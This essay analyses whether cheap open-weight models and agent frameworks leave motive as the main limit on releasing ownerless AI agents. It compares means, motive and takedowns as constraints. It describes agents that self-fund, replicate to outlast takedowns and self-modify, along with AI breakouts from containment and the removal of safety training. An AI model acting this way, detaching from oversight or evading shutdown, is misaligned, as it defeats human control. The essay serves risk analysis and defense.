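# Do cheap open-weight AI agents leave motive as the main limit on rogue releases?

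## What a rogue release is, and what it means for motive to be the limit

A rogue release is the deliberate launch of an AI agent meant to run without an owner. The releaser, a person or group, starts the agent and then gives up control of it. The result is an ownerless agent, a running program that no person directs, supervises or answers for. A release counts as rogue whatever its purpose, whether that is writing poetry or committing fraud.

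Such launches have become practical because anyone can now download the two main ingredients for free: a capable model and the software that turns it into an agent. This has led to the claim that skill and money no longer hold anyone back, and that only the motive to make a release is still scarce. Whether that is right depends on what counts as a release and on what it means to call one factor among several "the limit".

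### Open-weight models and agent frameworks

A language model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that hold what it learned in training, which is very expensive. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, which lets them watch for abuse and cut off a customer. Others publish the weights as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. Most open-weight models come without the training data and often without the full code, so *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) avoids the term "open-source". A scientist would need the missing parts to rebuild the model from scratch, but they matter little to a rogue releaser, who gets the trained model without paying for the training.

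Publication also cannot be reversed, whereas a company can open a closed model later, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Once people have copies, the developer cannot recall them or see how they are used. The license may forbid some uses, but Özcan and colleagues note that developers have limited means to enforce it.

Open-weight models, which people can download, are not far behind the best closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts the lag at 3 to 12 months. The two estimates may use different measures, so they are only rough evidence that the gap has narrowed.

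A model by itself takes in text, produces more text, and stops. An agent framework is software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and act step by step without a person prompting it. The framework gives the model a goal and a record of what has happened so far, and the model produces a next action. The framework then carries out that action, such as opening a web page or running a program, adds the result to the record, and calls the model again. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a family of general-purpose frameworks that link a model to tools, memory, communication channels, scheduled work and helper agents.

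The scheduling lets a person walk away. *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, describes how one popular free framework handles it. The software runs in the background on the user's machine, and a timer starts the agent on a checklist of recurring tasks, every 30 minutes by default. The agent carries out items on the checklist, but not instructions that appear only in a reference document. The timer and checklist keep such an agent going, so it doesn't need to want to continue.

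A rogue release can use the same software as millions of ordinary AI agents. According to Bengio and colleagues, one free agent framework and its offshoots became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. Nearly every such agent still has an owner who pays the bills, reads the messages and can switch it off. A rogue release begins when the owner gives up that role.

### Releases and escapes

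The phrase "rogue AI" also covers events in which nobody releases anything. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, sorts these into four types: an AI system breaks into other people's computers, breaks out of its containment, escapes fully, or infiltrates an organization as an insider. By October 2026 the first two had happened, and he treated the other two as hypothetical. In a rogue release, the system doesn't have to break out of containment because the releaser lets it out.

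*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) makes a similar distinction between people who deliberately deploy self-copying agents and agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. A rogue release begins with a person deliberately deploying an agent, but no one steers it after launch. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which deals with detecting AI systems outside human control, warns that such systems do not have intentions in the way humans do. "Motive" here therefore always means the releaser's motive, which no longer plays a role once the agent is running.

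### Launch, survival and harm

Arguments about rogue releases often conflate three events: someone launches an agent, the agent survives without its releaser, and the agent does serious harm. A launched agent may not survive on its own, and survival is neither necessary nor sufficient for serious harm.

A viable release is one that keeps going without its releaser's money or help, and despite attempts to remove it. A dangerous release is one able to do serious harm, whether or not it is viable. An agent that covers its costs by selling harmless illustrations, and that nobody manages to delete, would be viable but not dangerous. If an agent damaged a hospital's records and ran out of money the next day, it would be dangerous even though it wasn't viable. Many releases would presumably be neither, ending without serious harm when the prepaid money runs out or a program crashes with nobody there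 to restart it.

The fullest account of survival comes from Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and spending resources, and that plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces without needing continued human participation. Such an agent has four properties. It works without real-time oversight, it gets and manages its own funds, it can move or copy itself so that no single actor can easily shut it down, and it can change its behavior as conditions change. Qu and colleagues arrange the road to that point in four levels:

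- **Level 1, the sponsored tool.** The agent can browse, run code and carry out long tasks, but a human sponsor supplies the accounts, the computing and the money. Stopping the program or revoking its credentials ends it.
- **Level 2, the self-funding agent.** The agent controls funds of its own and its income covers its running costs, which is the break-even condition. It still depends on a particular host or account, so a host can switch off even a rich agent.
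- **Level 3, the replicating agent.** The agent treats any one machine as disposable and sets up new copies elsewhere, passing on its keys, instructions and memory. What persists is a lineage of copies, provided that new ones appear faster than takedowns remove the old.
- **Level 4, the self-adapting agent.** The agent also revises its own strategies, tools and code, tests the revisions and withdraws those that fail, so that it can keep going when markets or platform rules shift.

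Qu and colleagues describe the last level as "launch-and-detach", meaning that the agent keeps running whether or not its developer wants it to. They wrote in April 2026 that no fully self-sovereign agent yet existed, though people had built partial ones.

A viable release corresponds roughly to Level 3, though an agent could also outlast its releaser without earning an income, by running on donations from strangers or on computing that somebody else unknowingly pays for. A rogue release needs only the abilities of Level 1 and a sponsor who leaves. A higher level shows only that an agent would be harder to stop. The ladder doesn't measure harm, and a Level 1 agent may do far more of it than a Level 4 agent.

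### What makes a constraint binding

A rogue release requires a model, a machine, some know-how, some money and a person who wants to do it. Calling one of these the limit is a stronger claim than calling it necessary. It means that this one is what economists call the most binding constraint. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) advised governments of poor countries to look first for the most binding constraints, those whose loosening does the most good directly, instead of working through long lists of worthy reforms. These may not be the obstacles that look largest on paper. For example, a country may tax foreign borrowing very heavily, yet abolishing the tax could have a "minuscule" effect on growth if the country lacks investment demand, because firms with nothing to invest in have no use for cheaper loans.

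The binding constraint on rogue releases is the requirement whose loosening would raise the number of releases, while loosening the others would change little. Calling motive the binding constraint is therefore a claim about how many releases occur. Qu and colleagues are mostly concerned with whether self-sovereign agents can exist. They answer the objection that cloud companies and governments will prevent such agents by saying that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". That rebuts the objection to their claim about existence, but it is closer to a concession here, because the question of what limits releases is about prevalence.

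### A simple model

The requirements can go into one line of arithmetic:

surviving releases = people × share willing × share of the willing who are able × share of launches that survive

The first three terms give the number of launches, assuming everyone who is both willing and able launches one agent. Including the last term gives the number of viable releases. All the numbers that follow are invented and only illustrate how the model behaves.

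Suppose that 100 people in a population of 1,000,000 would like to make a rogue release. If 1 in 1,000 of them is able to, the expected number of releases is 0.1. If better tools make half of them able, the expected number rises 500-fold to 50, even though nobody has become more willing. Motive is then the limit in the sense that the share of able people can at most double, so any larger rise in releases has to come from more people wanting to make one.

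Suppose next that 1 launch in 1,000 survives. The expected number of viable releases from the 50 launches is then 0.05. The number of willing people would have to grow twentyfold to raise that to one if nothing else changed. The table starts from this situation and changes one thing at a time.

| Change (all numbers invented) | Launches | Viable releases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0.05 |
| Every willing person becomes able | 100 | 0.1 |
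| Three times as many people are willing | 150 | 0.15 |
| 1 launch in 10 survives, instead of 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 5 |

On these assumptions, the scarcity of motive limits the number of launches, while takedowns and running costs limit the number of viable releases. Two people could therefore disagree about "the limit on rogue releases" and both be right, if one means launches and the other means viable releases.

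Dangerous releases should be counted separately, before applying the odds of survival, because an agent that can do damage in an hour doesn't need to survive for long. If 1 in 25 of the 50 launches could do serious harm, there would be two dangerous releases, even though the expected number of viable ones is only 0.05. Poor odds of survival mainly protect against agents that need months to do damage.

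### Why the product alone does not settle it

The smallest factor in the formula is not necessarily the binding constraint, because doubling any factor doubles the result, whether that factor starts at 1 in 2 or at 1 in 10,000. Willingness is the smallest share in the example, but the change in survival increased viable releases the most because the table assumed a hundredfold improvement in survival and only a threefold improvement in willingness. If those two assumptions were swapped, the change in willingness would produce 5 viable releases and the change in survival would produce 0.15.

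The answer therefore depends on how far each factor can still move. No share can exceed the whole, but real-world conditions set a tighter limit. The share of willing people might hardly change from decade to decade, or one admired release might inspire many imitators. Hosts might keep removing agents at the present rate, or a single technical advance might leave them unable to track the agents. Settling these questions takes evidence about each factor, which the formula doesn't provide.

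Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, stresses that binding constraints change over time, and offers a useful rule for finding them: "A constant cannot explain a change." If launches rose sharply over a year in which the number of willing people stayed flat, motive could not account for the rise, so another constraint must have eased. That would be good evidence that skill or money had been the binding constraint before the rise, but it would not show which constraint was binding afterwards.

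Security analysts have long multiplied factors in this way, and the practice has long been criticized. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the defense analysts' adage that threat equals capability times intent to a 1958 paper by J. David Singer, who described the perception of a threat as estimated capability multiplied by estimated intent. Later methods for protecting American infrastructure against terrorism multiplied threat, vulnerability and consequence. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) examined the weaknesses of these methods. The weakness that matters most here, raised in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011), is that the formula omits correlations among its terms, and these correlations can reverse the rankings.

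The same mistake is possible here, because the model uses the share of *willing* people who are able to launch an agent, which may be very different from the share of people in general. Those who want to set an agent loose may well be disproportionately hobbyists who know how. If 1 in 50 of them had been able to before the better tools arrived, rather than 1 in 1,000, there would have been 2 launches to begin with, and the tools would have multiplied them by 25 instead of 500. The survival term may also change. Tools that let unskilled people launch agents could add many badly made ones that soon fail, so launches could rise sharply with little increase in viable releases.

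People also don't act independently of one another. Tse and colleagues divide those who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. They consider what one tier passes to another more important than any single tier. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, which an ordinary user then only needs to download, so one able person can raise the share of able people everywhere. Tse and colleagues recommend weighing the factors together, by overall judgment, rather than testing each one separately.

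### Three positions

The first position is that free models and agent frameworks mean many people now have the skill and money needed for a rogue release, so the number of releases depends mainly on how many people want to make one.

The second is that most people willing to release an agent still lack the expertise, hardware and money to run a capable one and prepare it to operate on its own, so the main limit is still the releaser's means.

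The third is that launching an agent may be easy, but hosts, payment services, defenders and authorities can remove it, so the number of releases that last depends on takedowns.

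## The case that motive is now the main limit

The claim that only motive still limits rogue releases is a special case of an older one. For at least 25 years, writers on technology have warned of a democratization of destruction, in which technology gives ever smaller and less skilled groups the power to do mass harm. On this view, the difficulty of causing great harm has protected the world at least as much as people's goodwill has, and that difficulty is shrinking.

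### From rare materials to knowledge

The best-known early version of this idea is *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy 2000), by Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy wrote that nuclear weapons in the twentieth century had required closely protected information and effectively unavailable raw materials, and that biological and chemical weapons programs had tended to need large-scale activities. He expected the genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics of the twenty-first century to need neither large facilities nor rare materials. Knowledge alone would be enough, a danger he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He remarked that the world was lucky that Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years, was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

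Joy also worried that robots and engineered organisms, unlike bombs, could reproduce. Even if few people have a motive to release one, a single release may then be enough to cause mass harm. But Joy, who had worked on computer networks for 25 years, largely exempted ordinary software. He saw runaway copying on a network as a nuisance that would at worst disable a machine or bring the network down. An ownerless agent falls into the category he considered mild. Joy was writing before programs could plan, write code or spend money, so his judgment settles little about agents today, but it distinguishes the ability to spread from the ability to do mass harm.

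Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum expanded the argument into a book, *The Future of Violence* (2015), which covers drones and hacking as well as germs. They added that the same technologies spread the means of defense as well as attack, which may keep some attempted attacks from succeeding.

### Bostrom's inference

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine states have such weapons. Bostrom imagined that sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass could set off a nuclear explosion. Keeping the method secret would fail because any inventive science student could rediscover it, and confiscating the materials would fail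 because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. Similarly, nobody can collect all the copies of an open-weight model.

From this "easy nukes" story Bostrom draws an inference that runs roughly as follows:

1. People's motives vary widely. Any randomly chosen person has some small but appreciable chance of wanting to cause this kind of destruction, whether from hatred, nihilism, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity about what would happen.
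2. In a large population, a small chance for each person means that some such people exist. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for those who would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.
3. If the means are hard to come by, few people have them, and perhaps none of those few belongs to the residual. If the means are easy, the two groups overlap.
4. States cannot watch everyone closely enough to stop every member of that overlap in time.
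5. Somebody therefore uses the means, and if each use does limited damage, enough people use them for the damage to add up.

The second and third steps rest on simple arithmetic. Suppose that each person who has the means has a 1-in-a-million chance of wanting to use them, an invented figure. If *n* people have the means and decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*n*

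With 1,000 able people this comes to about 0.1%, with a million about 63%, and with 10 million more than 99.99%, even though people are no more malicious in the last case than in the first.

Extreme harm can threaten civilization even if it is only moderately easy to cause, while moderate harm has to be extremely easy to cause. Bostrom compares two technologies that each take a team of five semi-skilled people a year of work. If the team produces one bulky, fairly small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, and he doubts that civilization as a whole would be at risk. If it produces a germ that can kill billions from a single release, he expects civilization to fall within a few years.

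Bostrom did not claim that any existing technology meets this description. He leaves open whether one ever will, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none will. His argument is about what would follow if one did, and it applies to rogue releases only to the extent that launching an agent resembles connecting the battery.

It also differs from the claim that motive is the main limit. In the arithmetic above, attempts keep rising as more people gain the means, so a lack of means still limits the number of attempts. Anyone who claims that motive is the main limit must therefore show that most people willing to attempt a rogue release already have the means, and a large number of people with the means is only indirect evidence for that.

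### Motive and ability in the same person

The formula assumes that skilled people are as likely as anyone else to want destruction. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, disputes this in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), which takes Joy's essay as its starting point. He argues that large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability, and that the two may even be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose, and so is unlikely to want to kill huge numbers of people for no benefit. Disturbed loners who want to do this usually lack the ability.

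Amodei lists exceptions. Kaczynski evaded capture for nearly 20 years, the biodefense researcher Bruce Ivins seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. He considers such cases rare, and none of these attackers used a contagious germ, because they could not make or obtain one.

Amodei thinks AI will break the correlation because "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". A model that can guide an average person through a long and error-prone process would give the loner the ability of a trained virologist without the virologist's reasons to refrain. Amodei is most worried about biology, but he extends the argument to any field in which causing great destruction currently takes great skill and discipline.

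The evidence for the negative correlation between skill and inclination to attack is thin, as Amodei's own footnotes help to show. He acknowledges evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated, which seems to suggest the opposite. He answers that if an attack takes great skill, the people who succeed will be skilled even if skilled people in general are less inclined to attack. That reasoning is sound, but it also means that the biographies of past attackers cannot establish the correlation. His better evidence is that crimes requiring little ability, such as school shootings, attract people with little ability.

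Amodei thinks the best objection is that a model may be useful for an attack in principle without any bad actor being inclined to use it. Violent people might dislike a weapon that could infect them, does not suit their military fantasies and cannot single out particular victims. They might also lack the patience for months of work, even with an AI to guide them. Amodei considers this flimsy protection because motives can change for any reason or none, ideological terrorists have often been patient, and a very rare motive "only has to materialize once". He would still bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he worries about the total risk over millions of people and several years.

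This objection is weaker for rogue releases than for plagues. The releaser doesn't risk infection, and doesn't need patience if the agent works as hoped. Nor does the releaser need to want to kill anyone. Curiosity, the last motive on Bostrom's list, would be enough, as would mischief or a belief that AI deserves freedom. More people must therefore be willing to release an agent than to start a plague, although nothing in Amodei's essay indicates how many more.

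For the same reason, the negative correlation between skill and willingness may not hold for rogue releases. If the people willing to release rogue agents are mostly hobbyists who already have the skill, better tools would enable fewer new people to do so than Amodei's argument suggests. That would support the claim that motive is the main limit today, but weaken the claim that AI only recently made it so.

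People's willingness to do harm can also change when their means do not. Amodei notes that serial killing was very common in the 1970s and 1980s, and that mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s while serial killing declined. No new technology triggered the shift, and he believes killers were copying one another. The means cannot explain the shift, by Rodrik's rule that a constant cannot explain a change. Bostrom likewise expects a destructive act to attract more people once someone has made it famous. If rogue releases followed the same pattern, their number could jump in a year when the tools hardly changed.

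### From attackers to releasers

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, considers people who launch an agent and walk away, who were not the main concern of Joy, Bostrom or Amodei. It treats deliberately releasing AI agents as one kind of malicious use. Agents were too weak to do much at the time. The case today rests on how the skill and money needed for a release have changed since then.

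The strongest form of the case begins with people who already run agents. Free agent frameworks have spread very widely, and people who keep an agent running on a schedule have shown that they can start one. They can turn it into a rogue release by giving up control of it, which requires no new skill and, at least at first, no extra money. If rogue releases are still rare among these people, the obvious explanation is that hardly any of them want to make one.

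This is a good argument about people who run agents. It applies less to people who would like to release one but have never managed to run one, and these are the people whom better tools would make able to do so. Whether many people are still in that position depends on how capable the free models are and how much they cost to run.

### How far open-weight models trail

The latest measurements put the best open-weight models several months behind the best closed ones. In mid-2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open-weight models on skills used in cyberattacks. It gave them 70 separate tasks, the easiest suited to a technically minded novice and the hardest to an expert with over ten years' experience. It also tested them on simulated company networks. A complete attack on one of these networks takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert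 about 20 hours.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on the separate tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

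Epoch AI similarly estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months on its index of general ability since January 2026. *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, includes an October 2026 result that puts the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months.

| Source | Ability compared | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
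| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Open-weight models have stayed a few months behind closed ones in general ability, and the two 2026 estimates of the gap in cyber skills overlap, so the figures do not show the gap steadily closing. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using data from outside the institute, put the gap in general performance at four to eight months. The exact number hardly matters to a releaser, because the lag only delays the arrival of whatever level of ability a release requires. With a lag of half a year, people can expect to download by autumn a model that can do what a closed model could do in spring.

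There are two reasons to think that the lag in months makes the open models look better than they are. The first is that they finish the job less reliably. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, reported that the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in 6 and 7. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* considered the new results consistent with AISI's estimate of four to seven months, so a lag that sounds small can go with a large difference in completion rates. That difference matters for an agent with nobody to restart it if it fails. The second reason is that the simulated network, as NIST cautioned, had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

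The other reason is that the lag may be longer on extended tasks. *How far behind are open models*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites a test by the research organization METR of a version of Kimi K2 from November 2025. The model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person 58 minutes, but 80% of the time only on tasks of 15 minutes or less. That put it level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model that was about nine months old. Open models have improved a good deal since, so the 58-minute figure is out of date, but the drop in task length at the higher success rate matters for any agent that must work for weeks.

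Safeguards add little difficulty. In AISI's own tests they were barely an obstacle, and AISI points out that people who run a downloaded copy of a model can often easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic also runs filters alongside its models to block help with biological weapons, which Amodei says add close to 5% to the cost of running some of those models, but such filters don't apply to people running a downloaded copy.

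### How cheap a given ability has become

Prices have fallen faster than the lag has. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or roughly 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026) note in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that at that rate, a $50,000 car would cost $296 two years later.

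On a test of doctoral-level science questions, the cost of scoring 75% fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to about 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. This 750-fold fall is far from typical, since the average rate would have produced a fall of less than 50-fold over the same period. Other estimates are also lower than this example. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier work that found about 24-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and about 3-fold on another.

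Even at the lower rates of decline, money would soon stop being an obstacle to any fixed task. Work that now costs an agent $1,000 a month in model use would cost $40 a month after two years if prices fell 5-fold each year, and about $6 if they fell 13-fold. These figures hold only if the trend continues and applies to long-running agents as well as to exam questions, and the benchmarks do not test such agents.

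AISI's cyber tests are closer to an agent's work. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the weakest of these models on the network. But on separate tasks that it and a closed model both solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and the closed model cost $12.50.

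A releaser who does not want to depend on a company that serves the model can rent a machine to run it. Hardware for a capable small model costs roughly $1 to $2 an hour, or about $730 to $1,460 for a month of continuous use. Many people could afford a month, but far fewer would pay for years to run an agent they no longer control. Most of the 13-fold yearly gain comes from better models that run on the same machine, so the rent itself need not fall that fast.

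Some people don't need to rent computing power. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. If that is still true, someone with a good gaming computer can run a model close to the best of late 2025 and pay only for the electricity.

At these prices, the case that motive is the main limit is strong for launching an agent, since a short run costs less than many hobbies. The case is weaker for agents that need the abilities of the very best models, because the largest open-weight models do not fit on a home computer and open models are still less reliable than closed ones on long tasks.

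### When the tool may not work

Bostrom's imaginary bomb works every time someone assembles the parts, so the number of explosions is close to the number of willing people with access. But a launched agent may get stuck on its first day, lose its account or waste its money, in which case its releaser's willingness has had very little effect.

A high failure rate does not by itself refute the inference, because enough attempts can make at least one success likely, just as a large enough population can include people with a rare motive. If 1,000 people each launch an agent with a 1-in-1,000 chance of surviving, and the agents fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one survives is about 63%.

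The inference doesn't hold if the agents all fail for the same reason. Suppose that all 1,000 agents run on the same model and meet the same obstacle, and that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the model can get past it. If it can, all the agents survive. The expected number of survivors is still one, but the chance that any agent survives is 0.1%, compared with 63% if the agents' chances were independent. Rogue releases probably fall between these two cases, since many would use one of a few leading open-weight models and one of a few popular frameworks. A long series of failures would then be weaker protection than it looks, because the next model might get past the obstacle and every releaser could download it.

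Defenders of the motive position can reply that a releaser loses little by failing, so he can try again with each new model, whereas a bomber tends to die or go to prison. Joy's point about copying also applies, because a single success may be enough if an agent can reproduce, as some have done in experiments. The careful form of the defenders' position is about launches, so a release counts even if the agent doesn't last.

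This last reply saves the claim by narrowing it. Bostrom's conclusion is frightening because the bombs he imagines destroy cities. An agent that writes poems until its credit runs out neither causes moderate harm easily nor causes extreme harm with moderate effort, no matter how many people launch one.

### What the position predicts

If motive is the main limit, cheaper and better tools should no longer increase the number of attempted rogue releases. A year in which the price of a given AI ability fell 13-fold should see about as many attempts as the year before. The number should instead depend on how many people are willing to try, which could change because of a famous release, a new ideology or a wave of imitation.

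The claim that motive is now the main limit is hard to test, because willingness depends partly on price. A person may be curious enough to spend $10 on a release but not $1,000. If he declines at the higher price, it is unclear whether he lacked the motive or the money. Supporting the claim therefore requires saying how many more people would release an agent after each price cut. The table gives two invented histories.

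| Cost of a launch | Launches a year if motive is the limit | Launches a year if cost is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 960 | 10 |
| $100 | 990 | 100 |
| $10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Once the price reaches $10, the two histories have the same number of launches. They differ only in the earlier years, so a count from a single year isn't enough to identify which constraint limits launches. The same problem arises with skill if, each time the software becomes simpler to use, it brings in people who wanted to release an agent but not enough to learn how.

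If the number of known rogue releases stayed flat as tools got cheaper, that would not establish that motive is the main limit. People who are willing to launch agents may hold back because they have seen hosts remove other people's, in which case takedowns would be keeping the number down. The count may also miss attempts, since an agent that fails within an hour leaves little trace. If cheaper tools mainly added launches of that kind, attempts could rise steeply while the number that anyone noticed stayed level.

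## Two rival cases: the releaser's skill and money, or hosts and defenders, still set the limit

An agent may stop within an hour of launch because its releaser built it badly or gave it too little money. That would support the means position, which holds that the releaser's skill and money are the main limit on viable releases. The agent may instead stop because a host closed its account, a payment service refused it, or its targets were well defended. That would support the takedown position, which holds that the main limit lies in the agent's surroundings. Both positions accept that launching an agent is easy.

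### What written instructions leave out

The means position borrows its main argument from research on biological weapons. Some knowledge can be written in a manual, but tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and cannot fully put into words. A cook with a bread recipe, for example, still has to learn how the dough should feel. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, studied past weapons programs, including the American and Soviet ones, and found that gathering the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee a weapon, because success also depended on intangible factors. Her later book, *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), concludes that such programs are slow, difficult and expensive, and rarely achieve what their sponsors expect, however much they spend. If rogue releases are similar, a person who downloads a model and a framework still lacks the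 tacit knowledge needed to succeed.

In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) reach a similar conclusion about terrorists who want to destroy humanity. They share Bostrom's premise that some such people almost certainly exist, but rate the likelihood of terrorists causing existential harm as extremely low because the ambitions of such groups have far exceeded their abilities. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, sought nuclear weapons and even a machine for making earthquakes, but managed the Tokyo subway attack instead.

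Their account also suggests that skill and motive are linked. An attack on that scale would currently take several people working together toward the same aim, and few ideologies could unite a group around ending the world. If an agent could replace the team, one motivated person would be enough, so better tools would make up for a shortage of motivated people as well as a shortage of skill.

Kallenborn and Ackerman also describe the opposite trend, deskilling, in which better tools reduce the training a task requires. Student teams in an annual synthetic biology competition have done work that once only experienced staff in advanced laboratories could do.

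Deskilling can go further in software than in laboratory work, where a technique stays with the people who have practiced it. Someone who has learned to keep an agent running can put much of that skill into code and publish it. A well-tested agent could then spread as easily as a model stripped of its safeguards. Tacit knowledge may therefore limit rogue releases only until one skilled person publishes it as code.

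### Upkeep and reserves

The view that the releaser's skill and money still set the limit is better supported for the work after launch. According to Qu and colleagues, many of the risks that working agents face come from platforms, which suspend accounts, limit how often an agent can use a service, or change their policies. An ordinary agent's owner can notice and fix these problems, but a rogue releaser has to foresee them or rely on the agent to handle them.

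The releaser's money matters even if the agent earns enough on average to cover its costs. Suppose an agent costs $300 a month to run and earns a single payment of $3,600, equally likely to arrive in any month of the year, so that it breaks even over the year. If its releaser leaves it only $300, it has a 1-in-12 chance of still running when the payment comes. An identical agent with a $3,600 reserve is certain to last until then. These figures are invented, but any agent with irregular income has the same problem.

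The most capable models also need expensive hardware. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written in April 2026, Nathan Lambert roughly guessed that running an open-weight equivalent of Claude Mythos, a closed Anthropic model with strong cyber skills, would take about 100 high-end data center chips and cost about $10,000 a day. Far fewer people can get that hardware than can download a file, so he expected such a model to strengthen the best attackers without making every teenager a capable one.

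Tse and colleagues agree that the risk of misuse of the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and altering these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Z.AI, a company that helped produce their framework, publishes such models and so has an interest in that conclusion.

Lambert's figure of $10,000 a day is for one very large model, and the same ability will not stay that expensive. If its price fell 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman measured for benchmark scores, it would be about $770 a day after one year and $59 after two. The figure also assumes that one user has the hardware to himself. Someone who pays a company for each request shares the hardware with other customers and pays far less, but his agent is easier to take down because the company can refuse to serve it.

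Better software can also make up for a weaker model. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes how Niels Provos replicated findings from Mythos by running other commercially available models with a harness, which is software that coordinates what the models do. Building a good harness takes skill, which fits the means position, but other people can copy it once it's built.

### Agents that do their own upkeep

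The obvious reply to the means position is that a competent agent could do the upkeep itself. An agent that can repair other people's software and plan a project can presumably also repair its own tools and keep to a budget. The releaser would then only need to know how to start it.

This reply works for faults that leave the agent running. If a website changes its layout, an agent may detect that one of its tools has stopped working and rewrite that tool. But if the agent's own program crashes or its account is empty, it can't repair itself. Another copy might be able to repair it, which is one reason the replication experiments matter.

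Repairs can also make things worse. Qu and colleagues consider self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility, but they acknowledge that an agent trying to improve itself can break things that used to work, and that small early errors can build up over a long task. An ownerless agent has to detect its own mistakes because it has no owner to step in and restore an earlier version.

Even if agents become good at upkeep, the releaser's money still matters, because a skilled agent can run out of funds before it earns any. If the releaser's means set the limit, agents from skilled and well-funded releasers should last much longer than agents from beginners. If hosts remove both after about the same time, the releaser's means do not decide how long agents survive.

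### Defenses downstream of the model

The takedown position starts from an agent's dependence on other people for a machine, a way to pay, accounts and, if it is to do damage, a weak target. The best-known argument for concentrating on these points is in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that the main defenses against misuse must be downstream of the model, in the systems that attackers have to get past when they use its output.

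Narayanan and Kapoor argue that harm depends on context that the model usually lacks. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a swindler, because the fraud lies in how the swindler combines many innocent steps. A model could stop the swindler only by refusing steps that honest customers also need. They therefore expect refusal training to remain a brittle defense, though they grant that it hinders casual attackers. They put more trust in email filters, browsers that block malicious sites and staff training.

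These defenses are well suited to ownerless agents. People can easily remove an open-weight model's safeguards, but an email filter works the same way whether the sender is a person, a supervised agent or an agent with no owner. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect stronger infrastructure and better cybersecurity to also protect against AI systems that act against the intent of their developer or user.

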